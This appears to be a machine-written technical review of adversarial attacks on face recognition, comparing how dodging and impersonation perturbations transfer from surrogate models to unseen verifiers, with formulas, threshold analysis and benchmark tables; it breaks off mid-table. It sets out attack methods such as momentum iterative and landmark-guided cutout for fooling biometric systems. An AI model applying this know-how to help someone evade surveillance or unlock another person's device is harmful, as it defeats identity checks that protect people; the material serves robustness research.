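# Dodging and Impersonation: How Adversarial Face Images Transfer to Unseen Face Recognition Models

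## How face verification works and what the two attacks try to do

Face recognition software compares faces in images to work out whose they are. Phones use it to unlock, and border gates use it to check travellers against their passports. Almost all current systems use deep neural networks. Someone who can compute how such a network's answer depends on each pixel can find a small change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the answer wrong. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

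An attacker alters a photograph of one person, the source person, to make a face recognition model give a wrong answer. In dodging, the attacker wants the model to stop matching the altered photograph to other photographs of the source person. In impersonation, the attacker wants the model to match it to one particular other person, the chosen identity.

Attackers seldom have access to the internals of the system they want to fool. They can instead compute the alteration on their own model, called the surrogate, and then try the altered image on the target system, called the unseen verifier. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that also produce the intended result on the unseen verifier. Researchers commonly believe that dodging transfers well and impersonation transfers poorly. Evaluating that claim requires understanding what a face recognition system computes and what each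 attack must achieve.

### From two photographs to one answer

A face verification system decides whether two pictures, such as a passport photograph and a frame from a border gate camera, show the same person. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe the steps in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. A face detector finds the face in each picture and draws a box round it. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then turns and scales the face so that these fall in standard positions. Some systems also even out pose or lighting at this point, for example by generating a frontal view. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, and a matching step compares the two lists.

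The preparatory steps affect accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz note that better alignment raised one well-known model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard test set of face pairs. Experimenters usually set these steps before they run any attacks. For *RobFR*, a benchmark that covers 15 ordinary open models, nine defended ones and two commercial services, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran one detector over all their photographs and cropped every face to 112 × 112 pixels. With three colour channels, that gives an attacker 37,632 values to adjust.

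The list of numbers that the network produces is called an embedding. The model in the alignment example was FaceNet, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) built at Google. Each of its embeddings has 128 numbers and is scaled to length one, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. They trained the network on triplets, each with two photographs of one person and a third of somebody else. The training penalty for a triplet disappears only when the embeddings of the matching photographs are closer together than those of the mismatched photographs by a set margin. After enough training, the distance between two points on the sphere can be used to measure how different two faces are.

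Some papers report that distance and others report the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which makes results look less comparable than they are. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ of length one, the squared distance $d$ and the cosine similarity $c$ carry the same information:

$$d = \lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2c$$

So $d$ runs from 0 (the same point) to 4 (opposite points), while $c$ runs from 1 down to −1.

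A verifier is a model together with a threshold. It outputs "same person" if the squared distance between two embeddings is below the threshold, and "different" otherwise. Yang and colleagues computed a threshold of 1.432 for one public copy of ArcFace, a widely used face model. Putting that into the formula gives $c = 1 - 1.432/2 = 0.284$, an angle of about 73.5 degrees. The gate opens if the angle between the embeddings of the passport photograph and the camera frame is smaller than that.

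That threshold applies only to that copy of that model, so a distance or score means little unless you know which verifier produced it. In the same benchmark, the threshold was 1.159 (a cosine of 0.42) for FaceNet and 1.683 (a cosine of 0.16) for MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, returned scores on their own scales, with thresholds of 0.326 and 51.23.

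### Choosing the threshold

Ideally, any two photographs of the same person would be closer together than any two photographs of different people. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) sets this as the criterion for a face embedding and explains that networks struggle to meet it because one person's face varies a great deal between photographs and different people can look alike. When same-person and different-person distances overlap, any threshold will misclassify some pairs, and whoever sets it has to choose which kind of mistake to favour.

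The usual yardstick is the false acceptance rate, or FAR, the share of pairs of different people that the verifier accepts as the same person. In the notation of Schroff and colleagues, lightly simplified, for a threshold $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{FAR}(\delta)=\frac{\text{number of pairs of different people with } d \le \delta}{\text{number of all pairs of different people}}$$

Suppose a tester has 100,000 pairs of different people and the verifier accepts 100 of them. The FAR is 0.001. If the tester lowers $\delta$, the verifier may reject some of those 100 pairs but can't accept any new ones, and the total stays at 100,000. A stricter threshold (a higher number on the cosine scale) can therefore only lower the FAR or leave it unchanged. However, it also makes the verifier reject more genuine pairs, such as a traveller and their nine-year-old passport photograph.

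Attack papers set the threshold in different ways. Yang and colleagues used the optimal value under LFW's standard protocol. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, wanted to be closer to real deployments, so they set each threshold at a FAR of 0.001 on LFW. That aim is sensible, but LFW's protocol has only 6,000 pairs, so fewer than six wrong acceptances determine the threshold. The choice matters when comparing attack results because a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

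### Why there is no class label to attack

The gate in the example does verification, which means it compares one photograph with one other. Identification is the one-to-many task, in which a system compares a new photograph with a gallery of stored ones and names the person. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can do identification by running a verification between the new photograph and everybody in the gallery. Most research on attacks concentrates on verification because it has a settled test procedure and the findings largely apply to identification too.

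They carry over because face recognition is usually "open-set", meaning that the people a system compares were not in its training data. *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification*, a 2024 paper on training classifiers, explains that the world has about eight billion people and nobody can collect photographs of them all. The system must still tell strangers apart, using a single threshold for every pair.

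This sets face verification apart from object recognition, where most research on adversarial examples began. An object classifier has a fixed list of outputs, such as "dog" or "teapot", and an attacker can try to lower one output or raise another. Many face networks are trained the same way, with one output for each person in the training set. After training, however, engineers ignore the output layer and keep only the embedding beneath it, as Zhong and Deng describe. The traveller at the gate has no output of her own, so there is no score for her name that an attacker could lower.

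"Open-set" also has another meaning. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, use it for identification in which the person in the new photograph may not be in the gallery, so the system must be able to report no match. For an attack on a verifier, the relevant distinction is whether the training data included the person.

### The eyeglass frames of 2016

The two goals got their names in a setting that had class labels. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked three networks trained to recognise 2,622, 143 and 10 people. They altered only a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, and used full knowledge of each network to compute the frames' colours. The colours were chosen to lower the probability of the wearer's own class for dodging, and to raise the probability of the chosen person's class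 for impersonation.

When the researchers altered the image files directly, every attempt succeeded except for some impersonations on the network with 2,622 people, where the success rate was 91.67%. Results varied more when three of the researchers wore printed frames. Each dodged recognition in at least 80% of the photographs, although one needed larger frames to do so on one network. Impersonation depended heavily on who was trying to pass for whom. Four of the six pairings worked in roughly 88% of photographs or more, and the other two in about 16%. The researchers had expected dodging to be easier, since any wrong name will do. All these figures come from networks whose internals the researchers knew, so they don't show whether the attacks transfer to other networks.

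A decade later, *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for hiding identity in images, still treats the frames as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition.

Different people care about the two goals. Dodging appeals to people who want to escape surveillance, whether they are criminals or simply object to being watched. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a shopper who does not want merchants to recognise her and wants to be able to blame the failure on chance. Much recent work presents dodging as privacy protection. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), for instance, observes that researchers have studied adversarial makeup mainly for impersonation and argues that it can also protect privacy. Impersonation mainly worries people who run face login systems. A successful attacker could unlock somebody else's phone or laptop or, in another scenario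 from Sharif and colleagues' 2016 paper, make surveillance systems in distant places report the same person at the same time.

The term "dodging" is used loosely. In the sense above, the system still detects the face but fails to match it. Sharif and colleagues treated hiding the face from the detector as a separate attack. Dodging also requires less than what Wei and colleagues consider proper de-identification, where the altered face should match nobody. Most identification experiments count a dodging image as a success even if it matches another person.

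### The two goals as distances

Without class labels, attackers have to state their goals in terms of embeddings. Let $x$ be the photograph to alter, $x'$ the altered version, $x^r$ the reference photograph on the other side of the comparison, and $D$ the squared distance between two photographs' embeddings. In the formulation of Yang and colleagues, dodging is

$$\max_{x'}\; D(x', x^r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

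where $x^r$ is another photograph of the source person. Impersonation is

$$\min_{x'}\; D(x', x^r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $x^r$ is a photograph of the chosen identity. At the gate, a dodger starts from a pair that the verifier accepts and tries to drive the embeddings apart until $D$ passes the threshold. An impersonator starts from a pair that it rejects and tries to bring them together. Neither formula contains the threshold itself. This suits an attacker who does not know where the unseen verifier draws its line and can only push as far as possible in the right direction.

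An objective of this kind, which uses distances between embeddings instead of class labels, is called a feature-level loss. Zhong and Deng tested whether attacks using this loss transfer better than label-based attacks. The photographs had no class labels, so for the label-based attacks they used the training identity that the surrogate ranked highest for each photograph. The feature-level attacks transferred more often for every pairing of surrogate and unseen verifier they tested. They suggest this may be because the substitute labels are inaccurate and very numerous, while the embedding spaces of different face models have more in common.

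The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the maximum norm above, it limits the change to each colour value separately. Zhong and Deng allowed a change of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the range, which is hard to see. Other experiments limit the overall size of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm), which permits larger changes in a few pixels if the rest barely change. The eyeglass-frame attack was restricted to a small area but could use almost any colour there. Success rates under these different limits can't be compared directly, and a larger budget usually raises the success rate.

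### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can solve the problems above directly. Operators of real services do not share this information, so white-box results mostly indicate the worst case.

A query-based attack has no access to the system's internals and learns only from its replies. Some services return a similarity score, while others return only "same" or "different", which makes the attack harder. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) addresses the harder case. Its method starts with an image that already meets the goal, either random noise for dodging or a photograph of the chosen identity for impersonation. It then makes random changes that bring this image closer to the source photograph, and keeps only those after which the system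 still gives the wrong answer. This can take many queries. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, a 2023 paper on small visible patches, allows 10,000 for a dodging attempt and 50,000 for an impersonation. Zhong and Deng object that an operator could notice so many queries fairly easily.

In a transfer-based attack, the attacker runs the white-box computation on a surrogate model, without querying the target system beforehand, and submits the finished image once. The surrogate and the unseen verifier may differ in training data, loss function and architecture, and the attack works only to the extent that the two models share the same weakness.

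### The basic iterative attack

In most transfer experiments, the attacker computes the gradient of the distance $D$ on the surrogate, which shows whether raising each colour value in the image would push the embeddings further apart or bring them closer. The simplest attack changes every value once, by the full budget, in the direction that helps the attacker. The iterative version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

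Momentum adds a memory of earlier steps. For dodging, each round does the following:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x D(x_t,x^r)}{\lVert\nabla_x D(x_t,x^r)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is a running total of the gradients, each scaled so that no single round dominates. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept, and $\mu = 0$ gives the plain iterative attack. The image then moves a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the total, and "clip" brings any value outside the budget back within it. Impersonation uses the same formula with a minus sign in front of $\alpha$. Zhong and Deng's basic version, with a budget of 10, runs for about 13 rounds with a step of one unit.

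Momentum keeps a running total of earlier steps to help the attack transfer to unseen models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced it for object recognition in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They argue that a single step fits the surrogate too loosely to fool it reliably, while plain iteration fits the surrogate so closely that the resulting images don't fool other models. The running total reduces this overfitting. In one of their tests, between two object classifiers, plain iteration fooled the unseen model with 22.8% of images, a single step with 28.2% and momentum with 48.8%.

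Face models only partly match that account. Zhong and Deng ran feature-level impersonation attacks between four face models, and iterative attacks without momentum transferred better than single-step attacks in ten of twelve pairings. Object classifiers had shown the opposite. Adding momentum raised the transfer rate in all twelve pairings.

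## Why dodging should transfer better, and where the argument fails

Zhong and Deng measured transfer with impersonation attacks because earlier work on deep networks had found targeted attacks harder to transfer. Applied to faces, the usual reasoning runs like this:

1. A dodge succeeds if the altered photograph's embedding lands anywhere outside a small region around the source person's embedding. An impersonation has to land inside one such region, the one around the chosen identity.
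2. Two models agree better on which changes damage an identity than on which changes lead to a particular other identity.
3. The surrogate's gradient is therefore partly wrong for the unseen verifier, and the error costs an impersonation more than a dodge.

### The size of the region

Take a cosine threshold of 0.3, close to the 0.284 of the public ArcFace copy. On the sphere of embeddings, the points that count as a match for a given reference photograph form a cap around it, like the part of the globe above a certain latitude. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, give the area of such a cap. Dividing it by the area of the whole sphere gives the probability that a random point falls inside:

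$$P(\cos\theta>\tau)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,I_{1-\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{n-1}{2},\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $n$ is the number of dimensions and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software computes. In three dimensions, a threshold of 0.3 gives a cap that covers 35% of the sphere, so the probability is 0.35. In 512 dimensions, the size of many face embeddings, the same threshold gives a probability of about $2\times10^{-12}$, or one in 500 billion.

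The cap shrinks so much because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to a right angle from any given point. *Phase transition in noisy high-dimensional random geometric graphs* (2021) derives the density of the angle $\theta$ between two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, which is proportional to $\sin^{n-2}\theta$. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 72.5 degrees, whose sine is 0.954. With $n = 512$, the density at that angle is $0.954^{510}$, or about $4\times10^{-11}$, times the density at a right angle. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes precise the folklore among statisticians that random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal.

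Faces have much in common, and their embeddings occupy a small part of the space. If they were random vectors instead, an impersonator would have to hit two trillionths of the sphere, and a dodger could land anywhere else. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated how many independent parameters are needed to describe face embeddings by comparing the distances between them with the distances between points on spheres of known dimension. They estimated about 16 parameters for SphereFace's 512-number embeddings and about 12 for FaceNet's 128-number embeddings.

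The probability is very sensitive to the number of dimensions. On a sphere whose surface has 16 dimensions, a random point exceeds a cosine of 0.3 about 11% of the time, which is too high for a real verifier's false acceptance rate (FAR). The ArcFace copy classified 99.5% of LFW's 6,000 pairs correctly, so it made about 30 errors. Half of the pairs show different people, so even if every error were a false acceptance, its FAR would be about 1%.

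FAR is the measured counterpart of the cap's area, since it is the rate at which one person's photograph lands in another person's region. *On the Capacity of Face Representation*, a 2017 paper on how many people an embedding space can hold, uses the chosen FAR to set the size of each person's region. Boddeti and colleagues later estimated an upper bound on how many distinct people a face generator could produce. For StyleGAN3, a widely used generator, the bound was 1.43 million at a FAR of 0.1%, about 18,000 at 1% and 562 at 10%. These figures are for generated faces, but they show how quickly the regions grow as the threshold loosens.

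On some test sets, the acceptance rates for unaltered photographs are much higher than the random-vector figure would suggest. *Adv-TGD*, a 2026 paper on impersonation with an image generator, reports rates for such photographs on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, that ranged from 0.8% on FaceNet to 13.6% on a small mobile network.

A FAR of 0.1% still leaves 999 of every 1,000 strangers outside the region. If an altered photograph landed at random in the unseen verifier's space, dodging would therefore almost always succeed and impersonation would almost always fail. But the photograph starts inside the source person's region, and a small perturbation budget limits how far it can move. Where it ends up depends on how much of the surrogate's guidance also holds for the unseen verifier.

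### Do two face models agree on direction?

Some evidence suggests that face models agree rather well. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, took ten ready-made face models that differed in training data, architecture or loss function. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of models, they used 11,856 photographs to fit a linear map from the first model's embeddings to the second's. They then ran a standard verification test, comparing mapped embeddings from the first model with embeddings from the second. At a FAR of 0.01, the single models accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average. The mapped combinations accepted 95%, or 91% when the map could only rotate the space.

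Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found much the same with newer models. Without a map, comparing embeddings from two face models was no better than guessing. With a map fitted on different people from those in the test, the comparisons matched an average of 96.66% of genuine LFW pairs at a 1% false match rate. They conclude that the models differ mostly in their coordinates and share much of the underlying geometry.

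Taken at face value, this undercuts the claim that models disagree about the way to a particular person. Suppose the unseen verifier's embedding $f_B$ were exactly a rotation $R$ of the surrogate's embedding $f_A$. For an altered photograph $x'$ and a reference $x^r$,

$$f_B(x')\cdot f_B(x^r)=\bigl(Rf_A(x')\bigr)\cdot\bigl(Rf_A(x^r)\bigr)=f_A(x')\cdot f_A(x^r)$$

because rotations preserve angles. Every score would be identical on the two models. Dodging and impersonation would both transfer perfectly, provided the thresholds were the same.

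They don't, so the rotation must fail for some images, most likely altered ones. Both groups fitted and tested their maps only on ordinary photographs. An attack follows the gradient away from ordinary photographs, making tiny changes to the pixels that move the surrogate's embedding a long way. Two networks can give matching embeddings for every natural photograph and still respond differently to such changes. Rubab and colleagues leave adversarial attacks to future work.

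Gradient alignment, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the unseen model's gradient for the same image, matters more directly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that attacks transferred better when alignment was higher, in a test on classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, a 2019 paper on object and digit classifiers, plots the gradients of a targeted attack on two models at once. For two conventionally trained networks, the gradients fell into shared clusters, so the directions toward a particular wrong answer were similar to some extent. The shared clusters disappeared when either network had been trained to keep the classes mixed together in its hidden layers. The similarity of targeted directions across models seems to depend on the training method, at least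 for classifiers.

For face models the evidence is indirect. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The face models they tested relied on different parts of the same face, whereas ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar parts. They expected this to hinder transfer but didn't single out impersonation. *Sibling-Attack* (2023), which adds a network trained on facial attributes to the surrogate, treats more similar heat maps as a sign of stronger transfer. Comparing heat maps by eye is a weak test, and neither comparison separates dodging from impersonation.

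Dodging can also fail to transfer. *Ulixes* (2020) is a privacy tool that alters photographs so that face recognition systems no longer recognise the person. The alterations worked on the same model trained with different data and across versions of one model family, VGGFace, but between other models there was "little to no cross-model transferability". The paper attributes this to each system having learned a different geometry of faces, with resizing between models as a possible further cause. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the linear maps, unless the models share a geometry for ordinary photographs but not for altered ones.

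A proper test would take pairs of face models, compute the dodging and impersonation gradients on the same photographs, and check whether the dodging gradients align better between the two models than the impersonation gradients do. Searches of the literature found no such measurement. For face models, the claim that dodging gradients align better is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one, and most of the argument depends on it.

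### What a wrong direction costs

The last step of the argument is easier to defend. Suppose an alteration turns the photograph's embedding on the unseen verifier through an angle $\varphi$, from $e$ to $e'=e\cos\varphi+u\sin\varphi$, where $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to $e$. Its new score against any reference embedding $r$ is

$$e'\cdot r=\cos\varphi\,(e\cdot r)+\sin\varphi\,(u\cdot r)$$

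If the surrogate's gradient were useless to the attacker, $u$ would point in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, $u\cdot r$ would then typically be about $\pm 0.04$.

Say the photograph scores 0.65 against another picture of the source person. A random turn of 40 degrees brings that down to about 0.50, and a turn of 72 degrees to about 0.20. The score against a chosen identity, which might start at 0.05, stays within a few hundredths of where it was. A large enough push in a random direction can therefore dodge, but it almost never impersonates. To raise the second score from 0.05 to 0.30 with a turn of 40 degrees, $u$ needs a cosine of about 0.41 with the chosen identity, roughly ten times what chance provides. (If the embedding can only move within the 16 or so dimensions that faces occupy, chance provides about 0.25 and the gap is much narrower.)

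*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in terms of boundaries. Each verifier has one boundary around the source person and another around the chosen identity. Both boundaries lie in different places on an unseen verifier than on the surrogate, so an image that only just crosses one on the surrogate may not cross its counterpart on the unseen verifier.

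So errors favour dodging if everything else is equal, but the calculation takes the angle as given. A small, misdirected change may not be enough for a dodge that needs a turn of 72 degrees, while an impersonation that needs only a small turn may require little correct guidance. The size of the turn each needs depends on the threshold.

### The threshold can reverse the order

Suppose a verifier gives same-person pairs an average cosine of 0.65 and different-person pairs an average of 0.05. The 0.65 is realistic, since *Adversarial Mask* (2021), a paper on patterned face masks, measured an average of about 0.7 for people without a mask.

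| Cosine threshold | Change needed to dodge | Change needed to impersonate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the dodger has to move the score three times as far as the impersonator. At 0.50, the impersonator has to move it three times as far as the dodger. The model, photographs and attack are the same in each row, and only the threshold, which the operator sets, differs. Dodging can therefore be easier against a strict verifier but not against a lenient one, even when both use the same network.

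The main objection to the geometric argument is that the distance to the edge of the chosen identity's region matters more than the region's area. The region is small at any of these thresholds, but an attacker with a good gradient doesn't have to find it by luck.

The table shows changes in score, but attackers have to produce those changes by altering pixels. A change of 0.15 towards a stranger could require altering the pixels more than a change of 0.15 away from oneself. This would have to be measured.

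### What RobFR measured on known models

The RobFR benchmark by Yang and colleagues can be used to check this. Its 15 undefended models fall into three groups. Four are public copies of well-known systems (FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace). Six were trained with the same loss function but have different architectures, ranging from a network small enough for a phone, with 1.2 million parameters, to a ResNet50 with 40 million. The remaining five, whose names end in "IR", share the IResNet50 architecture but were trained with different loss functions. All 15 scored between 98.2% and 99.7% on LFW at the thresholds that maximized their accuracy on that dataset.

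The researchers attacked each model with full access to it, using LFW's same-person pairs for dodging and its different-person pairs for impersonation. For every pair they searched for the smallest change that made the verifier give the wrong answer, and they reported the median. Their most effective method was C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. For dodging, it solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+k\,\max\bigl(\delta-D(x',x^r),\,0\bigr)$$

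where $\delta$ is the distance threshold and $k$ is a weight that the attack tunes. The second term is a penalty that disappears once the photographs are far enough apart to count as different people. From then on, the attack only tries to make the change smaller. Because this objective contains the threshold, it measures the distance to the verifier's actual boundary.

The table below lists the C&W medians from the strictest cosine threshold to the loosest. The changes are root-mean-square values on a scale of 0 to 255, so 0.55 means a typical colour value moved by about half a unit.

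| Model | Cosine threshold | Dodging | Impersonation | Dodging ÷ impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| FaceNet | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| SphereFace-IR | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| SphereFace | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Softmax-IR | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| ArcFace-IR | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| CosFace | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
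| MobileNetV2 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.42 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| MobileFace | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| ResNet50 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.44 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.59 |
| MobileNet | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.41 |

Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on every model except FaceNet, 14 of the 15. The same was true under the other three attacks, whether the limit applied to the overall change or to the largest change in any one value.

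The ratios mostly follow the threshold, as expected from the invented example. FaceNet has the second-strictest threshold and is the only model that was easier to dodge than to impersonate someone on. The models with thresholds between 0.34 and 0.36 have ratios of about 1.1, and those at 0.22 or below have ratios of 1.4 or more. AM-IR is an exception, because its threshold is even stricter than FaceNet's but dodging it took 50% more change than impersonation. The rank correlation between looser thresholds and higher ratios is about 0.59 with AM-IR and 0.86 without it, but excluding AM-IR after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

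AM-IR may be an outlier because it gives fairly high scores to all pairs, which could make 0.46 a lenient threshold. For example, if same-person pairs averaged 0.85 and different-person pairs 0.20 (invented figures), a dodge would have to lower the score by 0.39, while an impersonation would have to raise it by only 0.26. Yang and colleagues plot score distributions but don't give the averages, so the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

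The choice of thresholds probably explains much of the overall result. Scores for strangers tend to cluster together, while scores for one person vary with pose, age and lighting. The most accurate threshold is therefore just above the strangers' scores and well below the typical same-person score, so impersonation requires a smaller change in score than dodging. A bank that wanted a very low FAR would set a stricter threshold, and the same 15 models might then give a different count.

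### Why the paper's text disagrees with its table

Yang and colleagues call impersonation "generally harder than dodging" when they define the two goals, and they repeat the point in their list of findings. This doesn't hold as a general claim, because dodging was harder in their white-box tests on undefended models. The finding may refer to their separate tests on unseen models, since they don't say which results it summarises.

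That does not settle which goal transfers better. In a white-box test the attacker has the exact gradient, so the error that is supposed to hurt impersonation never arises. The table can refute the idea that a small target region makes impersonation hard in itself, but it doesn't measure how well an attack works on another model. Sometimes an attack transfers very poorly. In one row of results from *FACESEC* (2021), another robustness benchmark, an impersonation attack using a face mask succeeded every time when the attacker knew everything about the system, but in at most 2% of attempts when the attacker knew less. That system recognised a fixed list of people, so the result is only a rough guide to verifiers.

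Still, on some models dodging takes a larger change to the image than impersonation, even with white-box access. Using the momentum attack directly on ResNet50, Yang and colleagues needed a median maximum change per colour value of 1.75 to dodge and 1.11 to impersonate. Their transfer tests allowed 8. If an attack's effect grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, a surrogate's gradient has to be about 22% as effective as ResNet50's own to dodge and about 14% as effective to impersonate. For dodging to transfer better to ResNet50 at this threshold, surrogate gradients must therefore keep at least 1.6 times as much of their effect for dodging as for impersonation. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.7 for ShuffleNetV1 and 0.9 for FaceNet, so dodging would transfer better to FaceNet even if gradients for the two goals transferred equally well.

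## Transfer rates for both goals in the same experiments

At least four groups have compared how well the two goals transfer by testing both on verifiers that weren't used to compute the alteration. Dodging succeeded more often in almost every comparison. Its lead ranged from zero to 74 percentage points, and part of that range comes from how the researchers ran their tests.

### What a fair comparison needs

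Dodging and impersonation should be tested with the same surrogate, unseen verifiers and perturbation budget. One rule should set every threshold, because a strict threshold favours dodging. A very large or very small budget hides any real difference between the two goals, because both then nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

Some pairs count as successes before anyone alters a pixel, like the 0.8% to 13.6% of CelebA-HQ pairs in *Adv-TGD*. Let $r$ be the reported success rate and $c$ the clean success rate, meaning the share of unaltered pairs that already succeed. If the attack never undoes a clean success, the share of the remaining pairs that it converted is

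$$\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

A reported rate of 50% then becomes 49.6% if the clean rate is 0.8%, but 42.1% if it is 13.6%.

Dodging also has a clean success rate, which is the share of genuine pairs that the verifier wrongly rejects. It averaged 4% at a FAR of 0.01 for the single models that McNeely-White and colleagues tested. A stricter threshold raises this rate and lowers the clean success rate for impersonation, so published results that include clean successes are biased toward dodging when the verifier is strict.

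A dodging test should compare the altered image with a different photograph of the source person, as a border gate would. Some researchers instead compare it with the photograph they altered, which makes dodging harder. Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.3, and two photographs of one person typically score 0.65. The embeddings of those two photographs are about 49 degrees apart, so turning the altered image's embedding 23 degrees in the best direction is enough to dodge. If the test uses the original photograph, the embedding has to turn almost 73 degrees.

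### Who measured both goals, and how

The RobFR benchmark comes closest to these conditions. Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 undefended models in turn as the surrogate against the other 14, which gives 210 pairings for each goal. They allowed a maximum change of 8 for both goals and kept the thresholds from their white-box tests. The rates include clean successes, but these can't have raised them much. The least accurate model misjudged 1.8% of LFW pairs, so even if all its errors fell on one kind of pair (same-person or different-person), the clean success rate would be 3.6%.

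They ran four attacks on every pairing: the single-step, iterative and momentum attacks, and their own method, landmark-guided cutout. Before computing each gradient, landmark-guided cutout blacks out four small squares centred on randomly chosen facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and nose, so the alteration can't depend on one region that the surrogate happens to rely on. It transferred better than the other three attacks for both goals, and better than blacking out a randomly placed square.

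If Yang and colleagues based their finding that impersonation is harder on these transfer tests, the tests are good evidence for the common claim, because the lenient thresholds favored impersonation. The researchers also report similar overall conclusions on three other face datasets, including one with people in profile and one taken from video.

Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, began with the observation that people can recognise a picture printed on a cushion or a cup from many angles. At each step, their method does the following:

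1. It pastes the current image onto a 3D model of a pillow.
2. It picks a random camera position and lighting, and renders the pillow against a random background.
3. It feeds the rendered picture to the surrogate and traces the gradient back through the renderer to the pixels of the flat image.

The attacker uses the pillow only during the computation and submits the flat image. The group designed the method for object classifiers, then tested it on 500 LFW pairs for each goal, with an ArcFace surrogate and three unseen verifiers. They allowed a maximum change of 8 for dodging but 16 for impersonation.

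The most detailed figures in *FACESEC* are for systems that recognise a fixed list of 100 people. *FACESEC* tested five such networks with one photograph per person, so each percentage point represents one image. The weakest attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training photographs, so the surrogate combined the other four designs, trained on different photographs of the same 100 people. For impersonation, the chosen identity was the next person on the list.

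Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, edited visible features of the face. Their method, SAA-StarGAN, uses an image generator that can redraw a face with one attribute changed, for example with glasses or a different hair colour. It first tries 40 attributes one at a time and ranks them by how far each moves the surrogate's embedding. It then applies the top one or two. To control the edit, it mixes features from two layers of the generator:

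$$f^*=\beta f_{\text{conv}}+(1-\beta)f_{\text{res}}$$

The attack adjusts the weight $\beta$ until the surrogate gives the wrong answer. Khedr and colleagues ran this and eight other attacks from two surrogates, FaceNet and ArcFace, against nine unseen verifiers each. They set every threshold to give a FAR of 0.001. Their dodging formula compares the altered image with the original photograph, which is the harder test described above.

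The table shows selected rates, in per cent. The figures from Byun and colleagues are for their strongest attack, and those from Khedr and colleagues are for the momentum attack. The *FACESEC* figures are for an iterative attack with momentum.

| Study | Surrogate | Unseen system | Budget (dodging / impersonation) | Threshold rule | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | ArcFace | CurricularFace | 8 / 16 | not in main text | 99.4 | 73.0 |
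| Byun and colleagues | ArcFace | ArcFace (GhostNet) | 8 / 16 | not in main text | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Byun and colleagues | ArcFace | FaceNet | 8 / 16 | not in main text | 97.2 | 84.2 |
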